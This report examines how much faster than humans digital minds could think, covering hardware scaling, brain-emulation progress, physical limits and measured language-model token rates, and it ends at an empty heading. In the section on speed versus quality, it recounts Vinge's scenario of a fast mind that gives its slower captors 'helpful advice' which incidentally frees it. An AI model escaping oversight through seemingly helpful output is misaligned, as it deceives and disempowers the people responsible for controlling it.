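# Digital minds faster than human ones: how much faster hardware could make them, how they would communicate with us, and whether the speed is worth wanting

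## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that does a mind's work, that runs on computer hardware. For some forty years, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that such minds would think much faster than people do, by factors ranging from thousands to millions. At the lower end of that range, a forty-year scientific career would fit into about two weeks. Whether anyone should expect this depends partly on engineering and cost, and partly on how much of any job consists of waiting for something other than thought.

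The argument is that computer hardware keeps improving and electronic parts already switch far faster than neurons fire, so once a computer can do what a brain does, it will do so at many times the brain's speed. A recent version appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neural spike and still arrives at minds that think 10,000 times faster than humans on 2025 hardware. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what is possible in principle, not as an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take.

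Fast parts make a fast mind only if someone can arrange the work of thinking so that the whole mind advances at roughly the pace of its parts. Short versions of the argument leave out this premise, and most of the disagreement worth having is about it.

### From hardware forecasts to "speed superintelligence"

In the 1990s the usual question was when a computer would match a brain at all. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the human retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also relied on the hardware trend and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before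 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, considered how much computation a brain does and how quickly computers were improving, and estimated that sufficiently powerful supercomputers would arrive between 2004 and 2024. These are all dates for matching the brain. If computing power keeps doubling every two years after that, the same money will buy about 1,000 times the power twenty years later, but this does not necessarily mean 1,000 times the speed.

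In a bolder version of the claim, fast digital minds design even faster chips. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 essay by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and digital minds take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has exceeded every finite limit. When Yudkowsky put this to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, immediately objected that computer power is not the same thing as smartness and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument. Two years later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: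 The Moore's Law Argument*, described the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that it was not plausible as it stood, since nothing justifies an endless run of doublings at a fixed interval. The plainer claim does not depend on the explosion, because digital minds could be thousands of times faster than people even if they never got any faster after that.

Bostrom gave the plainer claim its present name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Citing the book, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a copied brain running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom says that such a mind would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human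 speed, and would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at a million times.

### Two kinds of digital mind

Bostrom's copied brain is a whole brain emulation, a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Hanson calls it an "em". Nobody has made one from a human brain. The other kind of digital mind copies little or nothing from any particular brain. It was also hypothetical when Sotala (2012) surveyed the field in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a general intelligence that engineers might build on whatever algorithms worked. Today the nearest thing to it is the language-model system, a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes its output one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long.

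The speedup factor is how many times faster than a human a digital mind completes the same mental steps. This definition applies directly to an emulation, which goes through the steps of the brain it copies. A language model reaches its answers by different steps, so measuring its speedup factor means choosing work that counts as equivalent, such as a translated page or a working program, and comparing how long the model and a human take to produce it. There is no reason to expect the same factor for every task. Calling either an emulation or a language model a "mind" leaves open whether it experiences anything.

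### Faster, better, more numerous

Thinking faster is different from thinking better. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a difference in kind. Chalmers likewise does not count an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, as an increase in intelligence.

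From outside, though, speed and quality can be hard to tell apart. A person with a thousand hours to consider each reply will usually write better replies than a person with one hour, and a correspondent who sees only the letters and their dates cannot tell whether the improvement came from time or talent. Vinge himself relies on this. He imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, and argues that over some years of his own time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. So speed can partly substitute for quality, but only on problems that the mind would eventually have solved at its old pace.

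Running more copies of a digital mind is different from running one faster. As Sotala points out, copying a digital mind costs little beyond the hardware to run the copy, so large numbers may be easier to achieve than high speeds. Katja Grace compares the two in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide she wrote for a reading group on Bostrom's book. A person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group does well when the job splits into parts, though its members then have to spend time communicating. Grace infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. She considers a possible counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast system might vary its approach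 from one attempt to the next. The reverse does not follow, because a million copies may be no quicker than one at a problem that can't be divided.

### Delay, flow and order

Four engineering terms distinguish these cases. Latency is the delay between sending a signal or request and getting the answer. If a letter to a friend abroad brings a reply in ten days, the latency is ten days. Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries each second. Posting a crate of books instead of the letter raises the bandwidth, but the reply still takes ten days. Throughput is the total work finished each second across all tasks. A launderette with thirty machines can finish thirty loads an hour, though each load still takes an hour. Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding workers does not shorten it. For example, a second coat of paint has to wait for the first to dry.

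The claim about fast minds concerns latency, which is how long one train of thought takes to finish. A data centre that holds a million conversations at once has very high throughput, but that alone is not evidence that any of the conversations is quick.

Sotala raised the same difficulty about hardware. By 2012, gains in computing power were coming increasingly from processors working side by side, so a future computer might not be able to turn its extra power into faster thinking if the thinking can't easily be divided among them. It might instead use the power for something like a larger working memory or more trains of thought at once. The brain itself is massively parallel, though, so at least some of what it does must be divisible, which gives the defenders some support.

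### Three trends under one name

Hardware forecasts usually cite Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965 he noted that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. The law is about transistors per chip, but people have since also used the name for increases in computing per dollar and in clock rate, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second.

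Writers in the 1990s had some excuse for treating speed, density and price as interchangeable. In the main text of his 1998 paper, Bostrom describes Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In the notes, he admits that it is unclear what exactly the law says, observes that density and speed had so far risen together, and proposes redefining it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil combines all three in *Turing's Prophecy*, where he says that speeds and densities double every eighteen months, so that the same money buys a machine twice as fast with twice the memory.

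Computing can get cheaper without getting faster, as Moravec's own recollections show. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent by 1970. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second over much the same period, and for another fifteen years after it. He proposed at the time to wire together a million one-chip computers, which would have multiplied the total number of operations by a million without making any single step faster.

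Of the three trends, only a rising clock rate directly shortens each step of a serial calculation, and even that helps only if data reach the processor in time. Leitl (1996) complained in the mailing-list exchange that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Anyone who uses "Moore's law" to forecast the speed of thought therefore has to specify which trend they mean.

### What the factors mean, and a project to try them on

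Any speedup is relative to something that keeps its old pace. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could feel an intelligence explosion if everything around them sped up uniformly. This report measures speedups against clock time, which is time as measured by an ordinary clock outside the mind. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. Writers on this subject mostly use that term loosely, for the amount of human-equivalent thinking that gets done, and this report will do the same until it discusses experience itself.

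| Speedup factor | Clock time for a year of thinking | Thinking done in one clock day | Thinking done in one clock second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 36 days | 10 days | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 11.6 days |

Such sums are worth doing because intuition is poor at them. Bostrom writes that a mind at 10,000 times human speed could watch a friend's dropped teacup descend for several hours. A cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter. Small factors matter too. Sotala notes that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

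Now take a research project that occupies one person for a year. She reads what others have found, thinks of a way to test an idea, runs the tests, asks colleagues for advice, and writes up the result. Give the same project to a digital mind with a speedup factor of 1,000. If the project were thinking and nothing else, the mind could begin at nine in the morning and finish before six the same evening. (The table counts all the hours of the year, nights and weekends included. A mind that never rested and did only the 2,000 or so hours that a person actually works would need two hours. The longer figure is the safer one, since an emulation of a human brain may well need its sleep.)

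Few research projects are thinking and nothing else. If the mind puts a question to a colleague who answers the next day, it has waited the equivalent of 2.7 years. To find out what the factor of 1,000 is really worth, one has to ask the following, in this order:

1. How fast could hardware run a mind, and is 1,000 within reach?
2. How fast do present AI systems work when someone times them against people?
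3. What does the speed cost, and how close together must fast minds be if they are to work with one another?
4. How much of the year's project consists of work that faster thinking cannot shorten?
5. How much can pass between the mind and the people who set the project and must understand its result?
6. Does the mind live through a year in those 8.8 hours?
7. Would a person have good reason to want such speed, given what it might do to deliberation and to stillness, the time in which one has no task?
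8. What pace should a society keep if some of its members can think this fast?

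## Estimating how fast hardware could run a mind

The usual estimate divides a chip's clock speed by a neuron's maximum firing rate. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, and ordinary chips run at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, so the ratio is ten million. If one chip cycle did the work of one neuron firing, a digital mind would think ten million times faster than a person and would finish a year-long research project in about three seconds.

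One cycle does not do that much work. Before a neuron fires, it adds up signals from thousands of other neurons, which arrive at different times and count for different amounts. To estimate a speedup, one has to know how many machine cycles, one after another, replace each step that the brain takes:

speedup factor = clock rate ÷ (neural steps per second × machine cycles per neural step)

The usual estimate puts in 200 for the neural steps and 1 for the cycles. Both numbers are too low.

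### How many cycles replace one neural step

The figure of 200 is a ceiling on how many times a second a neuron fires. Most neurons fire far less often. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 firings a second for recordings from human cortex and hippocampus. But a neuron keeps adding up its inputs between firings, and a shift of a few milliseconds in when they arrive can change whether it fires. Simulations therefore typically update every neuron once every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Using 10,000 in the formula instead of 200 cuts the factor from ten million to 200,000, before allowing for the work inside each step.

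A slightly corrected estimate still assumes one cycle per step but changes the length of the step. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after firing, so we can treat the brain as taking about 1,000 steps per second. If hardware did each step in one cycle, a second of thought would take about 1,000 cycles, and a chip running at 1 or 2 GHz would run a mind one or two million times faster than a human brain does. This would require separate circuitry for every neuron and every connection, all working at once. A processor that updated the brain's 86 billion neurons one at a time would need at least 86 billion cycles per step.

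The 1,000 operations per spike in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, represent a travelling pulse whose strength changes through 999 interactions, each affecting the next. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this covers only passing on a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how long that computation has to be, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor flips in series. Another thousand flips would lower the speedup factor to 5,000, and another 100,000 would lower it to about 100.

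Their guess is reasonable as far as the arithmetic goes. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the limits of fast computing in a 2018 paper, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. He points out that one processor needs about N steps to add N numbers, but N processors working in pairs need only about log N. Processors working this way could sum a neuron's 10,000 inputs in 14 rounds. At a few dozen transistor flips per addition, that comes to a few hundred flips.

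A timed simulation gives a very different number, 22.7 times faster than the tissue it represents. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections, on four Graphcore processors, AI chips that give every core its own fast memory. The speed is a record for this benchmark. If the model advanced in the usual steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each step took 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,800 cycles on a chip running at about 2 GHz.

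| Estimate | Neural steps per second | Machine cycles per step | Speedup at 2 GHz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual ratio | 200 | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| One cycle per millisecond | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000 operations per spike | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulation of 77,000 neurons (2026) | 10,000 | about 8,800 | 22.7 |

Very little of that time went on updating the neurons, which is the first and shortest step in each round. The cores then list the neurons that fired, send the lists to other groups of cores, look up every connection that a firing affects, and add its weight to the receiving neuron. The two corrections don't account for this communication and bookkeeping, which took the rest of the time.

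Hardware whose circuits behave like neurons avoids much of the overhead of simulating them. In BrainScaleS-1, described in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), voltages in analogue circuits rise and fall as they would in a neuron, only faster, so no processor has to solve equations for them. The system typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, and one silicon wafer 20 centimetres across holds up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million connections. A chip from the next generation of the same family, described in *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), has 512 neurons and runs 1,000 times faster than biology.

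So hardware can already run small networks of simplified neurons 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than biological ones. Larger networks are harder because they have so many connections. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that their square millimetre of cortex would need over 2,000 of the newer chips. A human brain with 100 trillion connections would fill about 2.3 million of the older wafers, and spikes would have to travel between them.

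### Why Moore's law stopped helping directly

Clock rate is in the numerator of the formula, so doubling it doubles the speedup factor if nothing else changes. Desktop computers' clock rates doubled roughly every two years between 1990 and 2004, rising from about 33 MHz to more than 3 GHz.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why this was possible. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock rate. Halving the voltage and all the transistor's dimensions halves the capacitance, cuts the square of the voltage to a quarter, and lets the transistor switch twice as fast, so its power falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter of what it was. Four of the new transistors fit in the space of one old one, so a chip of the same size has four times as many transistors, runs twice as fast and gets no hotter.

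This "Dennard scaling" ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage grows steeply as the voltage that separates "on" from "off" gets smaller. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives ½ × 1 × 2, so each small transistor uses as much power as the large one did, and four of them in the same space give off four times the heat. Manufacturers could not cool such chips, so they held clock rates nearly steady and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip.

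The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts. If clock rates had kept doubling every two years after 2004, they would be about a thousand times higher than that. The thousandfold gain that a forecaster in 2004 could have expected from two decades of Moore's law arrived mostly as more transistors working in parallel.

The speed of moving data has grown much more slowly than the speed of calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak calculating speed has grown by a factor of about 3 every two years, compared with 1.6 for memory bandwidth and 1.4 for the links between chips. Over twenty years, these rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. Data traffic took most of the time in the cortex simulation, so the two slower rates matter more for estimating how fast hardware could run a mind.

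Even so, Moore's law has made simulated brain tissue run faster. The fastest reported simulation of the square millimetre of cortex ran in real time in 2019, and the fastest now runs at 22.7 times real time. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, most of the gains on this benchmark have followed hardware improvements, with the running time shrinking roughly as the square of the size of a chip's features. The exceptions are systems built on reconfigurable chips, one of which reached about 20 times real time in 2023. More cores, with more memory close to them, helped because many cores can share the work of simulating a piece of cortex.

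### Splitting one mind among many processors

Sandberg distinguishes the total work in a computation from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Splitting the work among more processors can bring the running time down towards the length of the critical path, but never below it. This is the source of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a task that is not sped up limits how much faster the whole can get.

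In a brain, the critical path looks short compared with the total work. People can see a signal and respond in as little as 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 30 firings in a row, while billions of neurons are active. Those who expect emulations to be fast rely on this difference. If a data centre with 100,000 processors ran one emulation, each processor would handle about 860,000 neurons. Operators should then be able to add many more processors and speed up the emulation almost in proportion.

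The objection to adding processors is that neurons need one another's output. With more processors, each has less to calculate but must receive output from the others just as often. In the extreme case of one processor per neuron, almost all of them would be idle almost all of the time, waiting for spikes to arrive. More hardware could then run additional brains but could not speed up the first. Looking for large parts of a brain that hardly communicate with each other doesn't help either, because such parts would already be close to separate minds.

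The speedup at which this limit is reached depends on the wiring. At one extreme, every machine needs the spikes from the whole brain. To run the brain *s* times faster on *s* machines, each machine must receive all the traffic *s* times faster, so the total traffic grows as *s*². A network with a hundred times the capacity needed to run the brain in real time would allow only a tenfold speedup.

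Suppose that each machine holds a small cube of tissue and exchanges signals only with its six neighbours. This is plausible because nerve signals travel at only tens of metres a second and have to pass through the tissue in between. With *n* times as many machines, each cube has 1/*n* of the volume but 1/*n*^(2/3) of the surface area. If the whole system also runs *n* times faster, the traffic for each machine grows only as the cube root of *n*. A thousandfold speedup would multiply each machine's traffic by ten, which engineers could probably manage.

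Real brains lie somewhere between these extremes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model was divided among about 295,000 processes, and the average process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others, far more than six neighbours but far fewer than all 295,000. The messages averaged only 357 bytes, on a network that works best with packets of several thousand.

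To fix this, they bundled messages going the same way and forwarded them in hops. Messages had plenty of time to arrive because the model included delays like those of nerve signals in a real brain, averaging 76 time steps. With these methods they report a strong-scaling efficiency of 94 per cent, meaning that when they gave a model of fixed size more processors, they got 94 per cent of the ideal gain.

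This supports the expectation of near-linear gains, but the cortex simulation on Graphcore chips supports the objection. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four processors to eight, the speedup fell from 22.7 to 15.6 at best.

The two results are compatible. Each core in the human-scale model simulated about 7,700 neurons, so there was still a lot of work to divide. The square millimetre of cortex was a much smaller job that already ran well ahead of real time, and the extra traffic from a fifth chip outweighed the benefit of sharing the calculation further. Near-linear gains are therefore plausible for bringing a whole brain up towards real time. The argument about fast minds concerns speeds beyond that, where the measurements so far support the objection, at least for programmable chips.

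### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

The human-scale models match a human brain only in size. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it reproduces what a brain does, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. CerebroSim starts from brain scans that show regions and the bundles of fibres between them, and it generates individual connections by a rule whenever it needs them, so its wiring doesn't match any particular person's.

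These models have also been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one from 2023, the Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. If it could do research at all, the year's project would take it 65 to 119 years. A 2021 model of the human cerebellum, on Japan's K computer, ran 578 times slower than the real one.

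Copying a particular human brain is further off than simulating a generic one. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When the data were released, experts had fully checked only 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 cells. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announces a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain, says that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Running a brain also requires knowing how strongly and how quickly each connection acts, which a wiring diagram does not determine.

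The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours, and that the company plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. It is doubtful that the fly model counts as an emulation. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* described existing whole-brain fly models as basic and estimated that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away. It said a human emulation was "likely a few decades away". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise says that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but that mouse and human brains raise problems beyond their size.

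Nobody yet knows how much computing power an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail it has to include. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for running a human brain in real time. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18. It could run a person at about 1,700 times normal speed if the low figure is right and the work divides perfectly, but it would be more than 500 billion times too slow for real time if the high figure is right. Anyone who quotes a speedup for emulations is therefore assuming a particular level of detail, usually without saying so.

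### What physics allows

Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter can make at most about 10^15 transitions a second, about five orders of magnitude more than present computers. Faster switching would take more energy per transition than the bonds between atoms can withstand, and the material would start to break up.

He also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's bound for the most powerful computer possible in principle. A quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) of time to move to a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A one-litre computer that turned a whole kilogram of matter into usable energy would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, and could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits.

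Lloyd's number measures total throughput, so it is easy to misread as a speed. Divided among the 10^31 bits, it comes to about 5 × 10^19 changes per bit per second, which is a good deal less than 10^50 suggests but still about 27 billion times the rate of a 2 GHz chip.

If switching speed were the only limit, ordinary matter making 10^15 transitions a second could run a mind that needs 1,000 operations per spike five billion times faster than a person. The distance between the mind's parts limits its speed to much less than that.

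### How small a fast mind has to be

A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, and a nerve signal travelling at 17 metres a second crosses it in 10 milliseconds. (Some fibres are several times faster and many are slower.) For a digital mind to go through the same steps a million times faster, its signals must cross it in 10 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 metres in that time, so the whole mind has to fit within about 3 metres, however good its processors are.

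| Speedup factor | Time for a signal to cross the mind | Distance light travels in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 kilometres |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 metres |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 picoseconds | 3 millimetres |

These distances are overestimates, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, a question that needs an answer has to cover the distance twice, and switches add delay. Feng and colleagues report that a single hop between nodes on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds. A mind at 1,000 times human speed could spread across such a machine and have time for nine hops per crossing. At 10,000 times, one hop takes slightly longer than the time allowed for a crossing, and at a million times it takes about a hundred times as long as allowed.

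Neighbouring neurons are harder to accommodate than distant ones because the delay between them may be only a single time step. If that step is 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than the brain must deliver the signal in 100 nanoseconds, about a tenth of the time one network hop takes. Neurons that close together would have to share a chip, or at least a node, so a fast emulation requires a layout in which only the slow connections cross the network. Designers of a digital mind that doesn't copy a brain have more freedom, since they can arrange it to suit the machine.

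At a billion times human speed, the mind would have to fit into a space 3 millimetres across. In theory, that is enough room for the information, since a cube of diamond that size contains about 5 × 10^21 atoms, or nearly 50 million for each connection in a brain. The obstacle is heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that used the same energy for each operation and did a billion times as many per second would need 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large power stations. At a million times human speed, it would need 20 megawatts in a small room, which is extremely hot but no longer absurd.

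### A range for the speedup factor

A defensible estimate is that engineers might get an emulation to run about 20 to 10,000 times as fast as a brain on the kinds of hardware that exist now. So far, human-scale models have run at less than a sixtieth of a brain's speed.

The figure of 20 assumes that programmable chips can eventually simulate a whole brain as fast as they have simulated a square millimetre of cortex. It could be too high if a faithful emulation needs much more detail than these simple neurons have, or too low because the chips in that experiment were not designed to simulate brains.

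The figure of 10,000 assumes circuits that behave like neurons and run as fast as the BrainScaleS-1 wafer. It also assumes that about two million times as many synapses can be connected, over a faster network than LineShine's, without traffic between them limiting the speed, and that neurons this simple are enough to reproduce a mind. All of these are open questions. A different calculation in the supplement gives the same number, but this agreement isn't evidence for the figure because the allowance of 1,000 operations was only an illustration.

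Running a mind a million times faster than a human brain would require hardware that completes a neural step in about one clock cycle and fits the entire mind in a space 3 metres across. No known physical law rules this out, but no existing machine comes close at the scale of a brain. The example's factor of 1,000 is within the range, but an emulation would probably need purpose-built hardware to reach it. A language model has no neural steps to count, so its speed factor has to be measured by timing it.

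## Measuring how fast present AI systems think

In ordinary service, several of the strongest language models write about 60 tokens a second, and special hardware can run a very large model at nearly 1,000. A person talking produces about 3.3 tokens a second. These rates are easy to measure, but their ratio does not measure how much faster a model thinks, because a model may need far more tokens than a person needs words to reach the same result. It is more useful to compare how long each takes to do the same job equally well, but there is much less evidence about that.

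### Why the tokens come one at a time

A language model is a long, fixed calculation that takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to write them one at a time. Reading is much quicker because all the tokens of a question already exist, so the chips can process them at the same time.

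The calculation runs on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. For each new token, each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Chips do this arithmetic very fast, but most of them have no room for the weights on the processor itself. The weights sit in separate memory and have to travel to the processor again for every token, which sets a limit for a single user:

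tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, can produce at most 300 tokens a second for a single user on Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip. At two bytes per weight, the chip must read 16 gigabytes for each token, and its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second. The chip can do roughly 990 trillion operations a second and the model needs 16 billion per token, so computation alone would allow about 62,000 tokens a second, roughly 200 times as many. With a single user, the processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

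A much larger model can have the same limit. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has a trillion weights, but most of them belong to blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. According to VentureBeat (2026), each token uses 32 billion weights, stored at four bits each. That is 16 gigabytes again, so the bandwidth of one H200 would allow 300 tokens a second. The whole model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs several chips. Eight H200s together could reach 2,400 tokens a second for one user if exchanging results took no time, but in practice it takes a good deal.

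### Sharing the hardware

Operators rarely give eight such chips to one person. Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to the tokens of many users before fetching the next one, so serving a batch of users takes little more time than serving one. In the Llama example, about 200 users could share each reading of the weights before arithmetic limited the speed.

Each user still gets slower service as the batch grows, because the chips must also read a stored record of every user's conversation and, in a model like Kimi K2.6, different users' tokens need different experts. With 256 users, almost every expert is in use at every step, so the chips must read nearly all 500 gigabytes instead of the 16 needed for one user. That takes eight H200s 13 milliseconds. Each user can get at most about 77 tokens a second, but the total can reach almost 20,000, eight times what the same machine could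 produce for one user alone. This gives operators who charge by the token a reason to serve many users at once.

### Ways round the limit

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the large model's weights are read. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because the guessed tokens already exist. The program keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails the check. If a pass yields three tokens on average, the rate nearly triples, provided that guessing takes little time. The gain is larger when the text is easier to predict. The usual checking rule leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged.

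Another approach is to put the model's weights on the processor. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory among its processing cores. Running Kimi K2.6 takes about 20 Cerebras machines, each holding some of the model's layers. Tokens pass through the machines in order, so one user's token can be in an early layer while another's is in a late one. This lets many users share the machines without slowing each other much.

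Memory is no longer the main limit on such a machine. Cerebras says one of these chips has a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. Only a small part of a chip works on a given user's token at any moment, but even half a per cent of that bandwidth would allow over 6,000 tokens a second, yet the measured rate is below 1,000. Much of the remaining time presumably goes on passing results between cores and between layers, the same kind of delay that slowed the simulated cortex on Graphcore chips.

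Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has gone further and built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. The chip can run only that model, though owners can still make small adjustments to it (CNX Software, 2026). To fit the model in, Taalas stored the weights at three and six bits. A contractor who worked on the project concedes in The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that this clearly hurt output quality.

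A diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and improves many positions at once over a series of rounds, instead of generating one token at a time. The rounds must run in sequence, but there can be far fewer rounds than tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his weblog, measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. In June 2026 he got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from its open successor, DiffusionGemma. Google compared the 2025 model's performance with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time.

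### Measured rates

The best-documented fast result for a large model is Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times the rate of the next-fastest provider, which used ordinary graphics chips, and 23 times that of the median provider. The test used a private connection to a service that Cerebras offers only to business customers on trial, so users might not get that speed under heavy public demand.

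*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's fastest model as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Nine days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI put the rate at over 1,200. Taalas reported the 17,000 figure for its own system. Willison tried the company's public demonstration and joked that it was so fast a video of it would look more like a screenshot.

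| Model and hardware | Weights | Tokens per second | Who measured, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 1 trillion | about 43 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ordinary service | not published | about 60 | Artificial Analysis, 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest provider on graphics chips | 1 trillion | about 146 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
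| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordinary service | not published | 181 | Artificial Analysis, 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | not published | over 1,200 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 8 billion | about 17,000 | Taalas, February 2026 |

The slowest and fastest figures for Kimi K2.6 are for the same model, so the 23-fold difference between them comes from the hardware and how each provider runs it. The step from 981 to 17,000 tokens a second also involves a change of model. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K2.6 and was already old when Taalas built its chip. On Llama 3.1 8B, according to The Kaitchup, Cerebras reaches about 2,000 tokens a second and Groq, another maker of specialised chips, about 600. Taalas's method is therefore about eight times as fast as its nearest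 rival's, with some loss of quality.

Smaller models can be noticeably worse. Willison asked the smaller Codex-Spark and the full GPT-5.3-Codex to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual test. Codex-Spark finished much sooner, but its drawing merged the bird with the bicycle, and he thought the full model's was a lot better. One drawing is weak evidence, but anyone quoting a record token rate should also say how good the model is.

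### Fast service for the strongest models

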